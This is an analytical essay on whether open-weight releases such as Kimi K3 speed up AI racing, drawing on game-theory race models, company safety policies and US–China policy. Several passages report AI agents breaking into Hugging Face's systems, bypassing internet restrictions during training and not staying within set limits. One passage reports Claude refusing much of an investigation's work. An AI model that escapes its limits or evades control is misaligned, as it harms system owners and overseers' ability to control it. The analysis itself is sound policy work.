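| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge makes things worse because a team that doesn't know where it stands takes middling precautions. Once teams know, a weak one sees that it can win only by taking large risks, and a leader with a narrow lead sees that it could lose by being careful. Narrow leads are common because the top two of several randomly drawn capability levels tend to be close together, and they get closer as the number of teams grows.

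But extra teams can make the race slightly safer when capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

The percentages don't estimate real-world quantities. The model has one race and one decisive prize, whereas AI companies launch new models every few months and the company that comes second still has customers. The model also leaves out calendar time, so it can't show whether racing makes powerful AI arrive earlier. It is useful for working out the direction of an open release's effect.

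### What an open release changes in the model

An open release could add teams, since a group that couldn't afford to train a model from scratch can build on the released one. But when everyone's capabilities are known, the leader's safety depends only on its distance from the runner-up, so a release that lifts the eighth-best developer to sixth doesn't affect the leader. In 2026 the closest rivals of OpenAI and Anthropic were each other and Google, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about three months behind the closed frontier when it was released. On this reasoning, K3 narrowed the leader's margin only if one of the closed companies learned something from it.

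The release could also make developers more alike, as Bostrom expected, which means a smaller μ. With five fully hostile teams that know each other's capabilities, lowering μ from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of disaster from 83% to 92%.

An open release certainly gives rivals more information. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought research groups were close to ignorant of where they stood, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Public benchmarks have since made it much easier to compare developers. However, a closed launch reveals most of the same information, because anyone can buy access and test the model. An open release adds details of how the developer built the model and how much computing power that took.

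Openness might also reduce enmity, which would make the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams share technologies and discoveries to build trust. Losing matters less to a team that expects the winner to share its results. But Bostrom doubts whether others would believe a promise to share from a developer that can still close later.

### Altman's promise and the shorter tests

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to saying that an open release had changed a closed company's schedule. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, he called it "an impressive model" and promised much better models from OpenAI. He added, "we will pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*.

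Altman didn't say which releases he meant or when OpenAI had planned them, so his post doesn't show how much R1 shortened the schedule. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* guessed that he meant o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had already unveiled. If so, R1 would have moved the public frontier forward without making OpenAI develop anything sooner. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says DeepSeek's R1 cost-effective AI is impressive* reported that Altman also indicated OpenAI would keep to its research roadmap, which fits this reading. However, he had good reason to sound confident, since Nvidia's shares had just plunged.

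Altman might have been worried enough to write the same post if R1 had been closed but had the same app and low price. TechRadar's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek 'impressive'* attributed the commotion to R1's openness and its use of less advanced chips. But DeepSeek's app had also become the most popular free app in Apple's store that weekend, and people could use it without downloading the weights.

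According to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The story relied on eight people familiar with the matter, including outside testers, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) on Investing.com. Some evaluators had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

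If the report is right, OpenAI gave up caution for speed, but accounts differ on which rivals prompted it. City AM names Google, Meta and xAI, of which only Meta was then publishing the weights of its best models. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) blames open-weight competitors such as DeepSeek. Both retell the same newspaper story. The comparison with GPT-4 covers about two years, and DeepSeek's R1 had been out for less than three months of that time, so much of the cut in testing time may have come before its release.

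OpenAI explained its faster testing differently. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), revised four days after the report, the company wrote that reasoning methods let it improve models more often and with less training. It therefore wanted automated tests that could keep up, and occasional slower expert studies. A new version of an existing model may well need less testing than GPT-4 did, but the people complaining were doing the testing and presumably knew the difference between a small update and a new model.

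### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety rules both include provisions about competitors. OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. For example, a model counts as High in cybersecurity if it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets by itself. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, which poses a new kind of threat, it also needs them during development.

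OpenAI allows itself to relax these safeguards if another frontier developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are. OpenAI says it would stay more protective to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

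The argument for this rule is reasonable, but only for abilities the free model already has. If criminals can download a model that finds a certain kind of software flaw, stopping OpenAI's customers from looking for the same flaw protects few people and hinders honest users. OpenAI's flagship is usually months ahead, though, so relaxing its safeguards would give people abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. The rule fits OpenAI's smaller and older models better.

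Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that requirement with conditional promises. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but admitted that this hadn't happened yet. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

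The new promises are:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
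| A competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A highly capable model is, roughly, one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. The promise for a company in the lead closely resembles the race model's result that a leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. Anthropic doesn't say how many months count as "soon" or as a "significant lead", so it would have to decide this under pressure.

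The change may be smaller than it looks. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post whose writer takes significant responsibility for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy. Earlier versions included a warning that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But a company that openly breaks a promise to pause damages its reputation, and Anthropic would avoid that damage under the new terms because they include no such promise.

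### What open weights add to closed competition

The terms in both documents cover frontier developers in general, so a closed rival can trigger them as easily as an open one. Closed rivals are also usually closer in capability. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, the same day Anthropic released a new flagship model. Safety experts accused OpenAI of launching GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also operate independently for long periods. Even if the critics were right, competition with Anthropic is a more likely cause of any haste than an open model several months behind.

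An open model that reached OpenAI's High threshold would almost automatically lack the "comparable safeguards" in the company's rule, whereas a closed competitor could have them. The safeguards OpenAI lists are training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it, and limiting access to trusted users, and none of these holds once people can download the model.

TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that government evaluators found K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But K3 failed to run code of its choice in any of 41 tasks involving flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, while the strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 on average. K3 would therefore be a weak reason for OpenAI to relax the safeguards on a flagship model with much stronger hacking skills.

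Open weights could also undermine Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' precautions, which applies only if every competitor with a highly capable model can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic recommends that this argument include protection of the weights against theft, even by powerful states. A developer that publishes its weights would instead have to show that its model was harmless in anyone's hands. If it couldn't, Anthropic would no longer have to delay to match its competitors. No open developer is known to have a model that capable, so this is a concern for the future.

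An open model could also speed up releases at a company that prefers to hold back. Such a company might keep its strongest model private and sell one only slightly better than what people can get for free. When the free model improves, the company has to release a stronger one to stay ahead. Anthropic seems the most likely example, since it kept Mythos 5 from the general public. But K3 came close to Anthropic's Fable 5 on popular benchmarks in July 2026, and the public still couldn't use Mythos 5 in September.

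Launch dates are weak evidence that closed laboratories respond to open-weight releases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, eight days after Moonshot announced K3. But it released four Fable and Opus models between early June and late September, or about one every five weeks, so one of them would follow any randomly chosen date within eight days nearly a quarter of the time. Moonshot also hadn't published K3's weights by 24 July. It planned to do so on 27 July, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). If Anthropic was responding to K3, it was responding to the product and to Moonshot's promise to publish the weights.

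The effect on release dates is easier to see among the companies trailing the closed laboratories. Business Standard's *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals* reports that Chinese companies were speeding up their releases in the summer of 2026, after Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored close to the best closed models. A company that wants the best open model has a reason to hurry when another open model overtakes its own.

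### The pauses after Kimi K3

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in the months after K3, when a slowdown would have been unlikely if strong open models make closed companies less cautious.

In July, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. On 18 August the company announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. It was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its forthcoming model Astra might have crossed the Critical threshold for hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). At the end of August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

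OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions during training. Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it.

These decisions are good evidence that a strong open rival doesn't make caution impossible. They are weaker evidence that K3 had no effect, because the companies might have paused for longer without it. The pauses also put the companies at fairly little competitive disadvantage. Two weeks is about a seventh of K3's 95-day lag, and the two leading companies slowed down at around the same time, so neither gave the other much of an advantage. OpenAI was also following its own rule to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified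 adequate safeguards.

The new monitoring may delay OpenAI more than the two-week pause did. Constantin (2026) estimates in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that it takes about 20% more computing. If that applied to all of OpenAI's training, and training computing grows fourfold a year, the company would reach each level of training computing about seven weeks later. That is nearly the 52 days by which Moonshot later trailed Anthropic with K3.1 Pro. The real delay is probably shorter, since better algorithms also drive progress.

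But OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team that summer, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The summary mentions OpenAI's planned stock market listing and the departure of some of its leaders, but not open models. A listing could well put more pressure on a company's safety staff than competition from free models does.

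### Moonshot's limits on hacking ability

Moonshot also gave up some capability for safety. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, it said it had removed material related to hacking from the model's training text and reinforcement learning, but kept general coding skills. It aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express.

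On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5%. The restrictions doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but left most of the ability in place, and the restricted model still did better than K3. Nobody outside Moonshot had verified the results, and Maier cautioned in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that they came from a launch post, not a technical report.

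Moonshot's decision to filter is probably only weak evidence against the race model, in which a follower is the team most tempted to cut its precautions. The filtering probably cost Moonshot little revenue, since it kept the coding skills that most customers pay for. The Chinese government had also proposed export controls on AI hacking tools a week earlier, which gave the company another reason to be careful.

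Filtering training data is one of the few safeguards that can work after users download a model, because they can't switch on a skill the model never learned. Someone with enough computing power could still train K3.1 Pro to hack better. But if open developers routinely kept dangerous skills out of their models, closed companies would find it harder to justify weaker safeguards by arguing that those skills were already freely available.

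However, Moonshot's aim leaves plenty of room for more capable open models, because it rules out passing the best closed models at hacking but not coming very close to them. K3 trailed the American models by a wide margin, yet the UK's AISI still warned that the growing abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

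## Rivalry between the United States and China

Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China and the strongest closed ones from the United States, so many people who worry about racing worry about the two governments as well as a few companies. But Meta, an American company, led open releases until 2024, which suggests that the split depends less on nationality than on which developers are behind. A simple game-theory model shows why a developer that is behind might publish its model while one that is ahead would not.

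### Why followers publish and leaders don't

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, imagine several developers who each choose whether to open a model or keep it closed. Opening brings the developer help from the wider community, such as bug fixes, extensions and a reputation that makes hiring easier. It also helps rivals, who can study the model and build on it. Developer i ends up at position

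μᵢ = dᵢ + δᵢaᵢ + Σ Δⱼᵢaⱼ

where dᵢ is the scientific progress it would make if nobody opened anything, aᵢ is 1 if it opens its model and 0 if it doesn't, δᵢ is its own gain from opening, and Δⱼᵢ is what it gains when a rival j opens. The sum runs over all its rivals. The race is winner-takes-all, so each developer cares only about its distance from its best rival:

uᵢ = μᵢ − (the highest μⱼ among its rivals).

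A developer therefore opens its model when its own gain is larger than the gain it gives its best rival.

Suppose a leader is at 10 and a follower at 7. If the follower opens its model, it gains 1 and the leader gains 0.4. If the leader opens its model, it gains 1 and the follower gains 2, because the follower has more to learn from the leader's model than the leader has to learn from the follower's.

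| Who opens | Leader's position | Follower's position | Leader's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Follower only | 10.4 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Leader only | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| Both | 11.4 | 10 | 1.4 |

Whatever the other side does, the follower shrinks the leader's margin by 0.6 points by opening its weights, and the leader would lose 1 point of its margin by opening its own. So the follower opens, the leader stays closed, and the game ends in the second row, with the frontier at 10.4 instead of 10.

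The three views of open releases disagree about that 0.4. It would be close to zero on the spread view, higher on the acceleration view, and negative on the braking view, where the free model also takes revenue from the leader. The follower publishes its model in all three cases, since it only needs to gain more than the leader does. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's decisions to publish are therefore not evidence of whether the leaders gain anything.

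In this example, the leader's openness would move the frontier by 1, more than twice as much as the follower's. Mladenovic and colleagues take total scientific progress as the social goal, and by that standard both companies should be open. But the leader has a reason to withhold the release that would speed up the frontier most.

With three companies, a release can change which rival is strongest. Suppose a third company stands at 9.8 and would gain 2 from the follower's model. The release would lift it to 11.8, past the leader. The follower's strongest rival would then be 1.8 higher than before, while the follower would have gained only 1, so it would do better to stay closed. If the third company were also at 7, its gain wouldn't matter, because it would still be behind the leader. Chinese developers may publish so freely partly because the rivals they help most are usually not the leaders.

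The gains from releasing weights are hard to measure, but Kimi K3 shows what they can look like for a follower. A day after Moonshot published the weights, Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that Alibaba's cloud unit had made its own chips compatible with K3 and that a platform using Huawei's chips had been adapted too. Moonshot wants alternatives to Nvidia, and other companies were doing some of the work of making K3 run on them.

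The game leaves out money, which probably explains some exceptions to its predictions. Meta switched to a closed model while it was still behind, and a follower with enough paying customers might earn more from selling access than the community's help is worth. In the game, developers can also open a model partly, by publishing weights without the data or code, and they gain in proportion to how much they publish. The follower in the example would publish everything, but real followers usually publish only the weights and a report. They presumably think that publishing their data and code would help rivals more than it would help themselves.

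### Whether openness draws a lagging state into the race

A government two years behind in AI might decide that it can't win and seek an agreement, or spend its money on something else. If its companies can start from open models and published methods, they may get within a few months of the frontier at much lower cost. The leading government could then lose its lead and the other could take it, so both have a reason to hurry their companies. On this argument, an open release can intensify racing between states even if it doesn't advance the frontier.

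In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that the greatest risks would come in a tight race, with democratic and authoritarian competitors each abandoning caution for fear that the other would reach superintelligence first. American officials do reason this way. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and so "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

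American open weights once helped China stay close behind, since Chinese researchers experimented on Llama. But by 2026 Chinese companies benefited from the United States mostly through chips and the outputs of closed models. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic blamed export control evasion and distillation for letting China's AI trail closely behind. Neither requires an American company to publish weights. Openness still helps Chinese companies learn from each other, though their government could have them share models at home without releasing them to everyone else.

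Amodei thinks openness hardly matters to the contest between states. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or for repression. In a statement Anthropic published in July, he wrote that the most dangerous model "may be one that is trained in secret" and given only to China's army and security ministry. A ban on open weights would not prevent such a model.

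This is a good reply to anyone who thinks banning open weights would end the race. It doesn't quite answer the argument about a lagging state, because a secret project can start from public models and papers, which might make it worth attempting for a country that would otherwise have been too far behind. How much that matters depends on how strong the country's own developers are. It probably matters little for China in 2026, since Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek release the strongest open models themselves. It could matter more for a country that has chips and money but no strong developer.

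Others doubt that a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei says. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but considers the rest of the claim "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better frontier model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also count. If he is right, a lead of a few months matters less than either government supposes, but officials will still race for it as long as they believe otherwise.

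China's government may also become less willing to let companies publish. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes a draft of 16 October under which companies would need a licence to export the weights, code and training techniques of a model that meets any of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, about five times as many as for any Chinese model so far.
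- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or training efficiency.

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, meets the second condition, and the delayed GLM-5.5 would too, at roughly 3 trillion. The draft doesn't cover technology that is already public, which ChinaTalk points out gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the ministry was still taking comments, though nobody has shown that it hurried for that reason.

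According to ChinaTalk, the controls on frontier models mainly protect intellectual property. That fits the game, in which a player close to the front has more to lose by helping its best rival. Today's open models may therefore give way to Amodei's secret one, since a state that no longer needs outside help could stop its companies from publishing.

### Washington's response to Kimi K3

American officials had considered restricting Chinese open models before K3. In the summer of 2025, the Commerce Department circulated draft rules based on its supply chain powers, but other officials blocked them for fear of stifling innovation, according to an Axios report cited in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

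K3 revived the idea. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises New York Times reporting that the White House chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries spent weeks debating options that included sanctions, a trade blacklist for the developers and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly raised the possibility of sanctions on the day the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Claude.

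The first objection came from 179 American start-ups, which wrote on 22 July that losing access to foreign models would "function as a tax on intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). The industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), followed two days later. It asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", give start-ups and researchers more computing power, and pay for shared datasets and testing tools. It also defended ordinary distillation and called for narrow legal remedies against unlawful distillation.

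In the letter, the signatories mostly argued for spreading AI through the economy. They wrote that American leadership would depend on AI reaching factories, hospitals and farms, and not on "one frontier AI model". They also claimed that open weights spur innovation by increasing competition, but they meant competition among chips, cloud services and applications as well as among models, so the claim needn't concern the frontier. Many of them sell chips, cloud services or applications and gain when models are cheap.

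Google and OpenAI signed only after first abstaining, and Anthropic never did, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei answered on 27 July that he had never asked for a ban, and that one would shield American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed three other measures:

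- The United States should sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and should crack down on smuggling.
- It should stop industrial-scale distillation.
- Developers should have to put every sufficiently capable model through safety tests before release, whether the model is open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

The first two would slow Chinese developers whether or not they publish. The third would affect publication only if a model failed testing. Amodei thought testing would have to be global to work, and that China might agree because it too has reason to fear biological weapons.

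He also rejected the signatories' claim that wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccine takes years to reach everybody. The signatories have better evidence in computer security, and each side could be right about its own field. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, Claude refused much of the work because of its safeguards, so the company used a version of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 instead.

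The administration backed away from a ban after the companies protested, and turned to making American models more competitive. By mid-October it had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the trade blacklist over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Two narrower proposals were before Congress. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software that depends on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models by ten named Chinese developers, along with models substantially derived from them. The bar on derived models would probably cover Cursor's Composer 2, which is built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

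The measure that did take effect, the 19 November rule on overseas computing, restricts what Chinese developers can train but does not restrict publication. So the government ended up closer to Amodei's first proposal than to a ban.

A ban on using Chinese models would have had an uncertain effect on frontier progress. If Ball is right that free models deter investment, protecting closed companies from them would speed up progress, but if competition makes those companies move faster, the same protection would slow it down. American researchers could still read Moonshot's technical reports under a ban.

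### American open models, and whether one release provokes another

Since Meta lost its lead in open models, several other American companies have tried to win it back. One is Arcee AI, a company of about 30 people that bet much of its remaining cash on one model, Trinity Large, in late 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Arcee trained it in 33 days on 2,048 Nvidia chips with a budget of roughly $20 million. The model trails Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. Arcee co-founder Mark McQuade saw an opportunity when Meta seemed to lose interest in Llama.

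Nvidia contributes the most money to this effort. It publishes its own Nemotron models and has invested in Reflection AI, Poolside and Thinking Machines, the maker of Inkling. Zhou puts Nvidia's stake in Reflection at about $800 million. Reflection released its first open model, Beam, in early October, with 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time. Amazon followed with Ergo in December. Like Nvidia, Amazon sells the computing power people need to run free models.

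Joe Floyd, an early investor in Arcee, told the Journal that he repeatedly heard other investors refuse because "it will hurt my investment in Anthropic or OpenAI". These investors seem to accept part of Ball's argument, that free models reduce the value of closed ones, but they responded by withholding money from the open company. In the first quarter of 2026, nearly two thirds of the $255.5 billion that AI start-ups raised went to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

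The dates make it unlikely that K3 prompted most of the American releases. Arcee made its bet more than six months earlier. Poolside and Thinking Machines released models in the same month as K3, so they must have trained them before it came out, and Reflection had already raised over $2 billion. K3 may have sped up the release of Ergo, which came out four and a half months later, but Amazon hasn't said so. The American companies were responding to a longer run of Chinese releases and to Meta's retreat.

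One open release can lead to others by lowering what companies can charge. Suppose a company sells a closed model worth 7.5, and Moonshot publishes one worth 8. The company can no longer charge for its model's quality, so it gives up little by publishing it and may gain some help and attention. A leader whose model is worth 10 can still charge 2 and has no new reason to publish it. If releases spread this way, they accumulate below the frontier. People get more free models, but the leaders gain little that they didn't already have.

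The game has no such effect because it has only two companies and each compares only the gains from its own release, so neither one's choice depends on the other's. It also leaves out political pressure. Brookings and the signatories of the industry letter argue that the United States needs open models because China has them, and the Energy Department partnered with Arcee in July to build one for scientific research. Governments could keep that contest going even at a loss. It would be a race to supply the most widely used model, which wouldn't necessarily improve the best model or make its testing less careful.

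### The calls to pace the frontier

On 28 July, four days after the industry letter, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published their own letter. As Willison quotes it, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried about companies competing hard while AI speeds up its own development.

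Amodei signed, and in September made a fuller case. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI was helping to build its successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check its promises. Anthropic committed to this at once.
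2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, which would need government support for legal reasons.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, whose compliance would be hard to verify.

Amodei thought that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it to make AI systems do what people intend. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), offers principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five of them, including a speed limit to stop AI from completely taking over its own improvement.

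Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the September essay, but the American and Chinese governments didn't. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins" and Beijing called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei accepts that the American lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down alone. The size of that lead and the reason for it therefore affect his proposal.

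### How long a leader could slow down

If followers keep advancing at their usual speed, a leader can gain extra time equal to its lead by slowing down, whether it slows a little or stops completely. If it is seven months ahead and stops, the followers catch up in seven months. If it instead works at half speed, they catch up in 14 months, but the leader makes seven months of progress in that time, so it again gains seven months.

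Followers who depend on the leader would take longer to overtake it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China 6 to 7 months behind and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American companies. The difference comes from what the article calls drafting, after the way cyclists ride in each other's slipstream. This includes distillation, buying older training data at a fraction of the price, picking up ideas from American researchers and copying methods that others have already paid to test.

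Such a follower could still learn from the models the leader was selling when it stopped, so it might catch up in about seven months. But it would then have nobody to copy, and its own abilities would pass the leader's only after 13 or 14 months. The table uses a lag of 7 months with drafting and 13.5 without, on the assumption that the followers' computing power keeps growing as before.

| Extra time the leader takes | Follower that advances on its own | Follower that needs the leader's outputs |
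|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months behind | 7 months behind |
| 7 months | Level | Level at best |
| 12 months | 5 months ahead | Level at best |
| 13.5 months | 6.5 months ahead | Level, and about to pass |
| 24 months | 17 months ahead | 10.5 months ahead |

With Amodei's extra year, the United States would therefore lose its lead in either case, but China would move ahead only if its companies can advance without learning from American models. With an extra two years, China would move ahead in both cases. This is why people who disagree about distillation often disagree about pausing too. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, takes the pessimistic view, while 80,000 Hours argues that China keeps up only with American help. *America First*, an August 2026 essay, adds that pacing American companies would probably slow open models elsewhere too.

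The figure of 13.5 is rough. ChinaTalk starts from an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Based partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, the think tank estimates that distillation recovers half of that lead. But if training computing power grows fourfold a year and nothing else matters, a sixteenfold advantage amounts to two years, not 13 months. Drafting could then be saving Chinese companies much more than six months, or they could be making up the difference with their own ideas.

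The same estimate suggests that cutting the leaders' computing power would set them back less than one might expect. If 16 times the computing power is worth 13 months, each halving sets a company back about 3.3 months. American companies that gave up half their computing power would eventually lose about half of a 6.5-month lead, provided the Chinese companies gained as much from following the leaders as before. That is a large loss, but ChinaTalk concludes that the American companies would probably still lead.

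Companies could also keep developing at full speed but hold each finished model back for longer. ChinaTalk puts the real American lead at about nine months, two months more than the public lag, because American companies keep their best models private for a while. If they held each model back for six more months, followers who don't need American models would be only a month behind the best one on sale, and closed companies would find it hard to keep their customers without releasing something better. Followers who do need American models would stay seven months behind the best one on sale, and their real lag would grow to 15 months. The delay would allow more time for testing but would not address dangers inside the companies, such as agents escaping during training.

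Nobody yet knows how much the Chinese companies depend on distilling American models. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers can extract by 90 to 99%. ChinaTalk notes that the safeguards hide Claude's reasoning but not the code it writes or the actions it takes, and that a grey market in China resells access. If the safeguards work and Chinese models still keep pace, the companies are more independent than ChinaTalk thinks. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was late, which is weak evidence that they do depend on distillation.

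Moonshot has since scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and is looking for computing capacity in Europe, according to The Business Times. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says he expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

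Amodei's July proposals would lengthen the American lead, which his September proposal would use up. Anthropic's May paper said that action on chips and distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, enough to cover the extra year. It also said that a large lead would help American efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. But the Chinese government might be less willing to agree to limits while the United States was cutting off its supply of chips. If so, the measures that let American companies slow down alone would make the third of Amodei's steps harder.

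Open weights complicate a pause even if the two governments agree to one. Evaluators inside Anthropic or OpenAI can check what those companies train, but not what other people do with a downloaded model. If a trailing developer released the weights of a model as capable as the paused leaders' models, any company with enough chips could continue from there, including American companies outside the agreement. China's proposed export licences might help by letting the Chinese government keep such a model in the country, though the government would still have the model.
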